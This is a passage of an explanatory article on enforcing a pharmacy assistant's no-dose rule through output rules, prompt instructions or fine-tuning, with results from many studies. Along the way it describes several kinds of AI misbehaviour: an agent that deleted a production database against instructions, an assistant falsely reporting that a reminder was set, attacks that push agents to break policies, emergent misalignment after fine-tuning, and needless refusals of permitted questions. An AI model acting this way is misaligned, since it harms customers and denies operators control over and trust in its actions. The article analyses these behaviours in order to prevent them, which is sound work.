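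If the history contains the draft, the model will probably take "that" to mean 50 mg and may answer "No, stay at 50 mg." This gives the customer the dose that the rule removed, which may differ from the one on their label. A trigger that reads the same history may also wrongly treat 50 mg as an amount the customer already knows and apply the exception for repeated figures.

If the history contains the rewritten text, "that" means the dose on the label, as it does to the customer, and the model can answer "No, don't take more than your label says." The pharmacy should put the rewritten text in the history and keep the draft in a separate log for reviewers. If the vendor stores the conversation, the pharmacy needs to make sure the vendor's copy contains the rewrite too.

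This is harder when the software withdraws a message after displaying it, because the customer has read both versions. If the history contains only the fallback message and the customer asks "Why did you delete the 50 mg?", the model may deny having mentioned it. A short note in the history that the software withdrew a dose would let the model answer truthfully without repeating the figure.

A rule that edits only the newest message can leave unwanted text in earlier turns. API7's gateway has a setting that limits its input check to the latest turn, so that one old message doesn't block every later request. The gateway still forwards the earlier turns unchanged, including anything a masking rule would have removed. Anthropic requires an application to remove or rephrase the turn that caused a refusal, or clear the history. Otherwise, the refusals continue.

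### Actions need their own checks

Assistants increasingly act as well as write. The pharmacy might let its assistant order refills or schedule text reminders. Suppose a customer asks for a reminder, and the assistant schedules the message "Take 100 mg of tramadol" for eight o'clock. It then drafts the reply "I've set a reminder to take 100 mg of tramadol at eight." The output rule changes the reply to "I've set your reminder for eight. Follow the dose on your label."

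The reminder still lists 100 mg. The rewrite made matters worse, because the customer could have spotted a wrong dose in the original reply but now won't see it until the reminder arrives.

The pharmacy has to check the reminder before the scheduling system accepts it, but a guard for replies may not check it. Lenin and colleagues exclude tool calls, the structured requests a model uses to act, from HaloGuard's scope unless their text appears in the reply. Databricks doesn't pass the contents of tool calls to its evaluator. API7's gateway can scan the arguments of calls made through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, but a rule attached only to a model doesn't apply to those calls. The operator has to attach the rule to the tool server as well, or to the whole environment.

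Checking an action can be easier than checking prose, because a tool call has fixed fields. The reminder tool could accept only a time and a medicine from the catalogue, then use them to fill in a message template with no space for an amount. Deterministic software could enforce these limits without a guard model.

If a check blocks an action, the software should report the failure to the model before the model writes its reply. Otherwise the assistant may tell the customer "I've set your reminder for eight" when no reminder has been set. The output rule would let this reply through because it contains no dose.

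## Output rules compared with instructions in the prompt

Instead of using a trigger and a rewriter, the pharmacy could put its rule in the system prompt: "Don't tell customers how much of a prescription medicine to take. Refer them to the label or the pharmacist." This adds no step to the pipeline, so it doesn't delay replies, and the pharmacy can change the rule with one edit.

A model given the rule in its prompt can also plan the whole reply around it. Suppose a customer asks how to take tramadol. Without the instruction, the model may answer, "Take one capsule every six hours, or two if the pain is severe," and an output rule then has to remove the amounts that the answer depends on. A model instructed not to give amounts can write about food, alcohol and drowsiness from the start.

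Instructions in the prompt can work well. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had two open models play Taboo, a game in which a player describes a word without using certain related words. Listing the forbidden words in the prompt raised the share of Gemma 3 4B's descriptions that obeyed the rules from 34.0% to 91.2%. For gpt-oss-20b, the share rose from 24.7% to 72.2%, and to 97.4% when the model reasoned first.

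The same experiment only weakly supports the idea that planning produces better text. In another condition, software removed each forbidden word as Gemma wrote it and made the model continue differently. A judge model's ten likeliest guesses included the right answer for 17.0% of these descriptions, compared with 11.3% of the prompted ones. The difference is about 11 cards out of 194, but it counts against the planning argument. Candussio and colleagues suggest that an instructed model becomes too cautious and leaves out useful detail.

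### The "Pretty Please" argument

An instruction in the prompt has no trigger to detect when the model breaks it. If the model ignores the instruction, the customer reads the dose and the pharmacy has no record that anything went wrong.

*From Alignment to Access Control* argues against "Pretty Please" enforcement, which relies on the model to obey policies written in its prompt. An operator can write any policy this way, and it will seem to be enforced because the model usually obeys. In the paper's main example, a coding agent deleted a company's production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. Ordinary access permissions could have stopped it. Models make unpredictable mistakes even when nobody is attacking them, and attackers can get them to ignore their instructions. A longer or firmer prompt doesn't add a second layer of protection, because the same model still has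 to obey it.

The argument works best for strict policies. The paper's "Pretty Please region" contains only policies that software could have enforced deterministically. The pharmacy's rule that reminders contain no amounts is one of these, and giving the reminder tool no field for an amount would enforce it much better than an instruction to leave amounts out.

The argument is weaker for the dose rule. A guard model that decides whether "one with breakfast" is a dose is also a language model, so moving the rule from the prompt to a guard replaces one soft method with another. The pharmacy still benefits because it can measure the guard's errors, adjust its threshold and replace it without changing the assistant.

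Some policies can only be enforced softly. The paper's example is a rule against sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Researchers still disagree about what counts as sycophancy, so the paper accepts soft enforcement as the best available. If the pharmacy wants its assistant not to reassure customers who ought to see a doctor, it can sensibly start with an instruction and add a judging model as a second check.

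### More rules and longer conversations

Operators rarely give a model just one instruction. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, asked 15 models to write short texts following 1 to 12 rules, and checked every rule with a program. With eight rules, the models followed each one 40.7% of the time on average, but followed all eight only 5.7% of the time. The share of texts that followed every rule fell below half at three rules or fewer for 12 of the 15 models, and at seven rules for GPT-5.5, which did best.

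Many of these rules, such as requiring an exact word count or a sentence that correctly reports its own length, were much harder to follow than the pharmacy's. The models obeyed bans more often, following a ban on a particular word about 90% of the time and a ban on digits about 83% of the time across the tests. The dose rule resembles these bans, but it forbids a meaning rather than specific words or characters, so the model also has to notice that "a capful before bed" breaks it.

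Each added rule lowered the average success rate on individual rules to about 92% of its previous level. Adding a rule about competitors' prices to the pharmacy's prompt could therefore make the assistant slightly worse at obeying the dose rule. A separate output rule about prices would produce its own false positives, but it wouldn't make the assistant write more doses.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Vasileva found that failures on different rules were nearly independent, while *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) attributes them to interference between instructions. If interference is the cause, reorganising the prompt should help. In Vasileva's tests, asking the model to plan first made no consistent difference, and having it check and revise its answer let it follow at most about one more rule. But Vasileva had excluded rules that contradict each other. A real prompt that has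 grown over two years may contain several contradictory pairs, and looking for them takes little effort.

Perfect compliance disappears when the list of rules is long. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules to follow when writing an essay. The table shows how often two of the models followed every rule.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
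|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |

This measure counts an essay as a failure if it breaks even one of 80 rules, so a model could score zero and still obey the dose rule almost every time. The pharmacy needs the success rate for that one rule. Eliav also moved the rules from the system prompt to the user's message. With 160 rules, this helped two models, hurt two and made no clear difference to the fifth, so the pharmacy has to test both placements on its own model.

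A judging model can greatly overstate compliance. In a test with ten instructions from *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), a judging model rated 65.7% of answers fully compliant, while a program rated 21.3% fully compliant (cited in Kutomanov, *Instruction Capacity*, 2026).

Compliance also falls as a conversation continues. *SEQUOR* (2026) describes simulated 50-turn conversations with constraints taken from real conversations. According to Kutomanov, accuracy fell between the first and last turns by more than 11% with a single constraint, by more than 38% with several, and by more than 40% when the user introduced them one at a time. The exact figures should be treated with some caution because a model did the scoring.

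An instruction is easy to repeat, and in another experiment that Kutomanov reviews, repeating it at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to between 90% and 100%. The pharmacy's software could repeat the dose rule after each customer message. Repetition is less necessary for an output rule, because the software can give the trigger the full definition and only the recent messages every time.

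### Does naming a dose invite one?

Operators sometimes worry that "don't mention X" makes a model more likely to mention X. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using 2,500 prompts that had an obvious one-word answer. The instruction banned that word by name, as in asking for the capital of France without using "Paris". The model broke the ban in 44% of samples when it had at least an 80% chance of giving the word without the ban, and in 5% when that chance was below 20%.

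Most failures happened because the ban had too little effect, but naming the word sometimes raised its probability. This happened in 27% of the prompts where the model broke the ban and in 13% of those where it obeyed. Averaged over both outcomes, Rana's published results show that the instruction lowered the probability of words the model strongly favoured by about 56 percentage points and made almost no difference for words it was unlikely to use anyway.

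*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports a rebound in most of nine open models, but little or none in gpt-oss-20b. Its main measure compares a word's probability soon after the instruction forbidding it with its probability after a long stretch of other text. Some of the rebound may therefore come from the model having just read the word. The study also measured probabilities rather than finished replies, and several of the models were small and old.

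Neither experiment included a leading model from 2026. Vasileva's experiment did, and a ban on a named word was among the instructions that models followed best. Together with the Taboo results, this suggests that naming the forbidden thing usually helps models avoid it.

Rana's results still give reason for caution with questions that strongly invite the forbidden answer, such as "What's the usual adult dose of amoxicillin?", since almost any natural reply contains "500 mg". For such cases, Rana suggests filtering after generation and wording the instruction without the forbidden term, though the experiment didn't test other wordings. The pharmacy can do both by describing the category in the prompt, telling the assistant what to write instead, and keeping sample doses in the trigger's instructions, where the assistant can't copy them.

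### Small changes to the prompt

A prompt that works may stop working after an edit. In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave four open models questions with retrieved documents that sometimes disagreed or didn't contain enough evidence. The models had to answer when the evidence allowed it and otherwise refuse. The researchers scored refusals by F1 under three prompts. Before fine-tuning, each model's best and worst scores differed by 0.240 to 0.398. After fine-tuning, the difference was at most 0.034 for every model.

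This tests how much the prompt explains as well as how it is worded. The longest prompt had 1,965 words of detailed instructions, and the shortest had 40. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.429 with the long prompt and 0.031 with the short one, which is unsurprising if the short one left out most of the procedure. The low score with the long prompt is more worrying, because even detailed instructions didn't produce reliable refusals. The models were also old and fairly small.

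Rewording alone can also affect how well a model follows instructions. Kutomanov cites an experiment that gave models several close variants of each task and credited them only if they solved every variant. Scores fell by between 18.3% (GPT-5) and 61.8%. Some of that fall comes from the stricter scoring, since each extra variant is another chance to fail.

The same text can have opposite effects on different models. In *SOCpilot* (2026), a test of plans for responding to computer security incidents, adding the policy to the prompt slightly lowered violations by GPT-5.2 and greatly increased violations by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The pharmacy should therefore repeat its compliance tests after every change to the prompt or the model, as it does for the trigger.

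### The same rule in both places

Few studies directly compare output rules with instructions in the prompt, especially for text. The closest is *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025), which gave models up to ten instructions about matters such as length, format and keywords. It compared the models' first drafts with versions they had rewritten to follow the instructions. Given ten instructions, Llama 3.3 70B followed 66% of them in its first drafts. Choosing the best of five rewrites raised this to 70% with a judging model and 75% with a perfect checker.

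The judging model was right only 73% of the time, and better detection would have roughly doubled the gain. Rewriting also beat generating five new answers from scratch, which is evidence against the view that a model does best when it plans the reply around the rules from the start. But the drafts came from a model that had the instructions in its prompt, so the experiment measures what a check adds to those instructions. It did not test a check without them.

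In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches for tool calls rather than replies. They gave an agent requests designed to make it break a policy, such as a limit on transfers. They either put the policy in the agent's prompt or gave it only to a separate guard that judged the agent's calls.

| Where the policy was | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests rejected |
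|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 98.5% | 0% |
| In the agent's prompt (Claude Sonnet 5) | 14.8% | 8.8% |
| With a guard trained for this task | 8.2% | 7.5% |
| With Claude Haiku 4.5 as guard | 10.5% | 5.2% |
| With GPT-6-luna as guard | 16.6% | 15.1% |
| With PolicyGuard-4B, a specialised guard | 32.5% | 2.8% |

The prompt prevented most violations, and two of the guards let more attacks through than the prompt did. The trained guard did best against attacks, but it was trained on examples built the same way as the test. A pharmacy that buys a guard and never tests it might do worse than one that relies on a good prompt.

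A guard may work better than a prompt instruction partly because it has access to information that the model lacks. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), adding an organisation's rules to the prompt cut violations in risky cases from 95.3% to 40.7%. The researchers had withheld facts that the agents needed to apply those rules. The pharmacy's assistant can't follow the dose rule reliably without information on which ibuprofen tablets need a prescription. A trigger with access to the catalogue can identify them, although the pharmacy could also put that information in the prompt.

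An outside check enforces only the rules built into it. *NOMOS* (2026) describes software that turns a written policy into code that checks tool calls. Violation rates fell 26-fold on airline tasks and 4.5-fold on retail tasks. Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 26 broke clauses that the code didn't contain. A prompt can hold the whole policy, including clauses that nobody has coded.

### Using both

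Suppose the chain with 1,000,000 replies a day adds the instruction to its system prompt, and the share of replies that state a dose falls from 0.5% to 0.1%. The trigger still catches 90% of the replies that state a dose and wrongly flags 2% of the others, and 90% of rewrites still work. As before, the last column counts 50 units for each dose that reaches a customer and 1 unit for each needless edit.

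| | Doses written | Doses that reach customers | Needless edits | Precision | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 | – | 250,000 |
| Prompt only | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | – | 50,000 |
| Output rule only | 5,000 | 950 | 19,900 | 18.4% | 67,400 |
| Both | 1,000 | 190 | 19,980 | 4.3% | 29,480 |

With these invented figures, the prompt and the output rule each stop about the same number of doses alone, and together they stop 96%. Adding the prompt lowers the trigger's precision from 18.4% to about 4.3%, because the trigger flags 900 real doses instead of 4,500 while its false positives hardly change. They hardly change because nearly all replies were already permitted without the prompt. A manager who looked only at precision might think the trigger had got worse and switch it off, which would let another 810 doses a day reach customers.

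The chain should recalibrate the trigger, though, because replies now state doses one-fifth as often. A score of *s* ≈ 2.6 used to mean a 6.3% chance that the reply stated a dose. It now means about 1.3%, which is below the 2.2% at which a light edit is worthwhile, so the chain should leave such replies unedited.

The chain also needs to measure recall again, because the remaining doses may be worded in ways that are harder to detect. If recall fell to 60%, 460 doses a day would reach customers instead of 190.

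The table also leaves out any harm the instruction itself causes. In Shang and colleagues' test, the agent with the policy in its prompt rejected about 9% of harmless requests. If the chain's instruction made the assistant needlessly refuse just 1% of permitted questions, at 10 units each, it would add about 100,000 units of harm a day, and the output rule alone would be the better choice. No trigger would flag those refusals, because they contain no dose. The chain can find them by asking the assistant a fixed set of harmless questions (such as whether to take amoxicillin with food), both with and without the instruction.

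## Output rules compared with fine-tuning

The pharmacy could also train its assistant to stop giving doses. A fine-tuned assistant can follow the rule without a trigger, a rewriter or an extra line in the system prompt. But it may still give some doses after training, and the training can change unrelated replies.

### The same bans as a rule and as training

The closest direct comparison is between two methods in *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) for removing phrases that language models overuse, such as "voice barely above a whisper". One method intercepts the phrases during generation, and the other trains the model to avoid them.

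The interception method, called the Antislop Sampler, works as follows:

1. The model writes as usual, and software searches the text for banned phrases.
2. When a complete banned phrase appears, the software goes back to the phrase's first token.
3. It lowers that token's probability and picks again from the likely candidates.
4. The model continues from the new token.

Waiting for the complete phrase avoids blocking unintended words, which can happen when a rule bans single tokens. A model may write "catatonic" as "cat" followed by "atonic", so banning the token "cat" to prevent "catatonic" would also block every other word that starts with that token.

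The operator chooses a strength *s* between 0 and 1, and the software multiplies the probability of a banned phrase's first token by 10<sup>−10*s*</sup>. A strength of 1 is effectively a total ban. At lower strengths, the model can still use a phrase when nothing else fits. Suppose the operator bans "tapestry" at a strength of 0.2, and a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving. The word's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.0099, but the next candidate, "mural", has a probability of only 0.0005. The software discards candidates less than a tenth as likely as the leading one, so the model still writes "tapestry".

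The training method is *final token preference optimisation* (FTPO). Each time the sampler goes back, it saves the text so far, the token that began the banned phrase and several plausible alternatives. In one example, the text begins a story about a princess, the rejected token is the overused name "Elara", and the alternatives include "Nadia" and "Freya". Training raises the alternatives' scores relative to the rejected token's. It stops widening the gap once an alternative leads by a set margin, and it penalises changes to the scores of unrelated tokens.

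Paech and colleagues compared both methods with simple token banning and with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a common way to fine-tune a model on pairs of better and worse texts. They used Gemma 3 12B with lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 phrases, and GPT-5 graded the writing out of 100. The unmodified model scored 67.8.

| Method | Banned phrases removed | Writing quality |
|---|---|---|
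| Antislop Sampler | 100% | Slightly above the unmodified model |
| FTPO | 83% to 92% | 67.3 to 68.9 |
| DPO | 80% to 82% | 54.6 to 63.0 |
| Token banning | – | 28 with 8,000 phrases |

In the table, the DPO models scored 5 to 13 points below the unmodified model, although the paper's text gives the loss as 6 to 15 points. The gap between the training methods was wider on long stories, where the unmodified model scored 51.3, the FTPO models 47.5 to 52.3, and the DPO models 26.9 to 36.6.

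The sampler removed every phrase on its list without harming quality, but it cut throughput (the amount of text the system writes per second) by 69% with 1,000 phrases and by 96% with 8,000. Paech and colleagues call these worst-case figures because few operators need such long lists. Their software also wrote text in chunks before checking it, which wasted some work. A model trained with FTPO doesn't need the sampler, so it avoids this delay.

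FTPO's good result depended on limiting how far training changed the model. When the researchers raised the margin at which training stops pushing the model away from a banned phrase, the model avoided 98% of banned phrases, but its writing quality fell to 20. When they held the scores closer to their original values, quality rose to 70, but the model avoided only 56%. Llama 3.3 70B was more easily damaged, so they trained only its final layer, which removed 66% of the banned phrases.

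The pharmacy can learn less about doses from this experiment, because it tested phrases and sentence patterns rather than meanings. The sampler also needs the probabilities of candidate tokens, which a vendor may not provide.

### Turning corrections into training data

The sampler creates FTPO's training data as it works, and an output rule can create similar data. Each correction gives the pharmacy a question, a draft that broke the rule and a rewrite that didn't. For the question about taking amoxicillin with food, the rejected text contains "500 mg three times a day" and the preferred text refers the customer to the label.

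The simplest way to use these records is to train the assistant to imitate the rewrites. DPO uses the drafts as well. If *q* is the question, *y*⁺ the rewrite and *y*⁻ the draft, it minimises the average of

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid q)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid q)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid q)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid q)}\right]\right).$$

Here π is the probability under the model being trained and π₀ is the probability under the original model. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

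At the start, the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose training makes the rewrite twice as likely and the draft a tenth as likely. The bracket becomes log 20, or about 3, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to about 0.55.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, so it can fall even when the rewrite becomes less likely, as long as the draft's probability falls faster. The lost probability moves to other text, possibly text that nobody has checked. FTPO's penalties are meant to prevent this drift.

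Small edits make better training pairs than full rewrites. If both replies in a pair begin "You can take amoxicillin with or without food", the terms for that sentence cancel exactly, and training concentrates on what follows. If the rewriter rephrases the whole reply, the assistant also learns the rewriter's style.

The pharmacy could use the same pairs to train a better rewriter, as Bei and colleagues did for PolicyMem, and leave the assistant alone.

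### What the trained model inherits

The trigger selects which replies become training examples, so the assistant can learn to repeat its errors. At the chain with 1,000,000 replies a day, the trigger flags 24,400, but only 4,500 of those state a dose. If the chain trained the assistant on every correction, about 82% of the pairs would teach it to avoid permitted text. An output rule with this trigger might needlessly edit some replies about 10 mg tablets in stock, but an assistant trained on those edits might stop mentioning tablet strengths altogether.

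The 500 doses the trigger misses each day never become rejected examples, so training does not directly reduce how often the assistant writes doses like "a capful before bed". If the chain also uses unflagged replies as examples of good answers, it will train the assistant to write such doses.

Bad rewrites would also enter the training data as preferred answers. In the chain's example, these would include the 10% of rewrites of real violations that still contain a dose and the earlier bisoprolol rewrite that told a customer to follow an outdated label.

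Pharmacists should therefore check the pairs before training. This is feasible because a single day provides 4,500 real violations, which is probably enough for a first attempt. The chain can also train on the false positives if it reverses them, making the original reply about stock the preferred text and the needless rewrite the rejected one. The assistant can then learn when the rule doesn't apply.

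Checking matters more for training than for a live rule. If the chain finds that the rule's threshold is too low, it can raise the threshold immediately. It can't do this with a trained assistant, which has no threshold and leaves no record of the sentences it would have written before training.

### Canned replies in early chatbots

In 2020, Xu and colleagues compared a chatbot filter with training based on the same filter's decisions. The filter replaced flagged messages with a canned change of subject, which raised the share of acceptable replies in adversarial conversations from 55.0% to 87.2%.

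The researchers also tried to build the filter's behaviour into the chatbot. They ran a classifier over the training conversations. Wherever it flagged the last message or the reply to it, they replaced the reply with a suggestion to talk about something else, such as paddleboarding. The trained chatbot then ran without a classifier. They did this partly because anyone who downloads an open model can remove a separate filter.

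The table compares the two uses of each classifier, by the share of replies that people found acceptable.

| Classifier | Filtering the chatbot's replies | Preparing its training data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard safety classifier | 87.2% | 75.6% |
| Version trained on additional machine-labelled text | 83.9% | 78.3% |

Filtering did better with both classifiers, although the second difference is only ten replies out of 180 and could be chance. A third chatbot, which saw the replacement replies from the start of its training, reached only 68.3%. Xu and colleagues' better-trained classifier reached 94.4% as a filter, but they didn't train a chatbot using it, so there is no direct comparison for that figure.

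The automatic results looked better than the human ones. In replies to Reddit conversations, a classifier flagged 10.0% of the chatbot's replies before training with the standard classifier and 0.9% after. This was partly because the chatbot used a canned reply to change the subject in 66.1% of its replies. It almost never did so in ordinary conversations, so it had learned when to use the canned reply, but it may have used it too readily in difficult ones.

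Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) dealt with this problem in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, a follow-up on Facebook's BlenderBot 3. They tested several kinds of safety data on a version with 3 billion weights. They measured the quality of its replies with a model trained on human ratings, and their safety with a classifier.

| Safety data added | Good replies | Safe replies in the most adversarial conversations |
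|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 59.8% |
| Unsafe replies, as examples to avoid | 71.3% | 64.8% |
| One canned reply for unsafe conversations | 39.7% | 99.4% |
| Canned replies that name the topic | 87.7% | 99.4% |
| The same, plus canned replies in safe conversations, as examples to avoid | 90.4% | 99.6% |

When trained only on examples to avoid, the chatbot often became incoherent because the data didn't show what to write instead. When trained with a single canned reply, it used that reply far too often. Adding safe conversations in which the canned reply was wrong restored the original quality. This result supports the chain's use of reversed pairs.

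The safety figures are probably too high, because the classifier that measured them was also used to select the unsafe training examples. The public version of BlenderBot 3 kept a classifier and a canned reply after the model as a second defence.

### From canned replies to safe completions

Newer methods train models to give a useful answer that stays within the policy. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes one such method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. OpenAI had trained its earlier model o3 to decide from the request whether to answer or refuse, which made it sensitive to wording. The model fully answered a technical question about igniting fireworks but refused a more suspicious-sounding request for the same information.

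Safe-completion training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, a limited answer that leaves out risky detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In the second, the model writes replies and receives a reward for each:

$$r=h\times s.$$

The safety score *s* is 1 for a reply that follows the policy, 0 for a serious violation and something in between for a minor one. The helpfulness score *h*, also between 0 and 1, can be high for a reply that does what the user asked or for one that offers a good alternative.

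Suppose the pharmacy used this reward with its own policy, and a customer asked for the usual dose of amoxicillin. A reply that gives the dose might have *h* = 1 and *s* = 0, so its reward would be 0. A bare refusal is safe but nearly useless, so its reward might be 0.1. A reply that explains how to find the dose on the label and offers to call the pharmacist might get a reward of 0.7. Training therefore favours the kind of answer a good rewriter would produce.

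Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training, one on safe completion and the other on refusal. Outside reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. The main gain was in helpfulness, where reviewers favored the safe-completion model's reply in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3, but those models also differ in many other ways.

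GPT-5's remaining mistakes were also less serious than o3's. In a test on dangerous biology, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

Tests suggest that limited answers are hard to get right. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 sets of requests, each with a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task. When a model responded to an ambiguous request with a general answer on the same topic, a judging model rated the answer unsafe 58% of the time, no better than the 52% for direct answers. When the model turned the request into a safer task and answered that, the unsafe rate was only 19%.

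This is a reason for the pharmacy to train on specific, useful replacements, such as an explanation of how to read the label, which doesn't suggest a dose. A vague replacement like "Most adults take a moderate amount a few times a day" still does.

Wording also still affected whether models answered safely. Given five versions of each ambiguous request, they answered all five safely in only 53% of cases. In another 25%, they answered some versions safely and others unsafely.

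Uppaal and colleagues also took the requests that the models had answered unsafely, showed them to the models again without the answers, and asked what kind of response was appropriate. GPT-5.4 often chose a limited answer or a refusal, even though it hadn't given one. An output check may help with such failures because it separates the judgement from the writing.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method for improving refusals without retraining the model. The method steers the model's activations so that its refusals include explanations and constructive alternatives.

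### Changing the reply or changing the tendency

An output rule does not change the assistant's tendency to give doses. If someone switches the rule off, or the pharmacy connects the model to a new telephone service and forgets to attach the rule, doses reach customers at the old rate. Even while the rule is running, any dose it misses reaches the customer.

Fine-tuning reduces the tendency wherever the pharmacy uses the trained model. It seems to rarely remove the tendency completely, since 8% to 17% of banned phrases survived FTPO. Later fine-tuning can also undo some of the change.

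Fine-tuning can also affect replies outside its intended target. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a harmless but well-documented case in which the company's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI had trained them to adopt an optional "Nerdy" personality, and the reward for this style happened to favour metaphors about creatures. Replies in the Nerdy style made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin".

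During training, the habit also grew without the Nerdy instruction, by nearly the same proportion. Some of the models' own replies then became fine-tuning data, which probably strengthened the habit. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning goblins to the prompt of its coding tool, Codex.

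An output rule can't spread this way, because any reply that the trigger doesn't flag goes out unchanged. But the pharmacy could create the same kind of loop by training the assistant on the corrected replies. If every rewrite contains "The dose to take is on the label of your medicine", the assistant may start adding that sentence to answers about shampoo.

Training on harmful examples can have more serious side effects. In *emergent misalignment*, fine-tuning on a narrow task causes bad behaviour in unrelated areas. Betley and colleagues discovered it by training models to write insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course. The apparent purpose of the examples therefore matters as well as their content.

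The training data also affects what kind of harm appears. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice make directly harmful recommendations. Researchers disagree about the cause. Some think fine-tuning strengthens a harmful persona already present in the model, while others emphasise the intent implied by the data or the training process.

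The persona explanation has some experimental support. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found a small set of directions in the activations shared by four unrelated kinds of harmful training. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model produced misalignment without any fine-tuning. So developers may be able to limit the spread of misalignment, but only if they can change the model's activations during training.

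Fine-tuning on data that looks harmless can have side effects too. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) describes models that acquired a broad ideology after training on one deliberately chosen, narrow stance. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) reviews evidence that even benign fine-tuning data can somewhat weaken a model's safety training, and that accidental links between formatting and content can produce surprising behaviour.

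The pharmacy's corrections are neither harmful nor ideological, so broad misalignment seems unlikely. Excessive caution seems more likely, since the early chatbots readily overused their canned replies. The assistant might refuse to discuss tablet strengths, or tell a customer who has taken too much methotrexate to read the label.

To look for such changes, the pharmacy should ask the original and fine-tuned models the same questions about emergencies, stock and medicines sold without a prescription. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* points out that testing only the fine-tuned model can't show which problems are new.

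### Choosing a method

The choice between an output rule and fine-tuning may depend on whether fine-tuning is available. OpenAI is winding down its self-serve fine-tuning. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, existing fine-tuned models will run only until OpenAI retires their base models. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were due to shut down on October 23, 2026. A pharmacy that had trained its dose rule into one of them would have to repeat the training on another model, whereas an output rule would only need new tests. Tessl, a software company, notes that Google still offers managed fine-tuning for Gemini and Amazon still offers it for Claude.

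If fine-tuning is available, the chain can combine it with an output rule. Suppose training cuts the number of replies that state a dose from 5,000 a day to 500. With fine-tuning alone, all 500 would reach customers, compared with 950 with the output rule alone. With both, 95 would reach customers, assuming the same recall and rewriting success as before. As with the prompt instruction, the trigger's precision would fall, in this case to about 2%, so the chain should recalibrate the trigger.

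The pharmacy should probably start with a prompt instruction, which takes minutes to write, and add an output rule because a wrong dose can do serious harm. Fine-tuning becomes worthwhile if the assistant still states doses often, the definition has stopped changing and pharmacists have checked enough corrections. For a rule about tone, the prompt may be enough, because a miss does little harm and a trigger is hard to build.

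| | Output rule | Prompt instruction | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Definition of the category** | Best when software can check it exactly; a fuzzy category needs a well-tested trigger | Suits categories that are easy to explain but hard to detect, such as tone | Suits fuzzy categories with many reliable examples |
| **How often the model breaks the rule** | Frequent violations mean many rewrites; with rare ones, most flags may be false positives | Worth trying at any frequency | Most useful when violations are frequent, which also provides more examples |
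| **Cost of a miss** | Use when a miss is costly, preferably with another method | Enough alone only when a miss is cheap | Keep an output rule as well when a miss is costly |
| **Access to weights** | Not needed | Not needed | Needed, unless a vendor offers fine-tuning |
| **Delay for the user** | Time for checking, plus rewriting if the trigger fires | Almost none | None from the rule itself |
| **How often the policy changes** | Edit the definition and retest; some triggers need retraining | Edit the prompt and retest | Collect new examples and train again, so best for stable policies |
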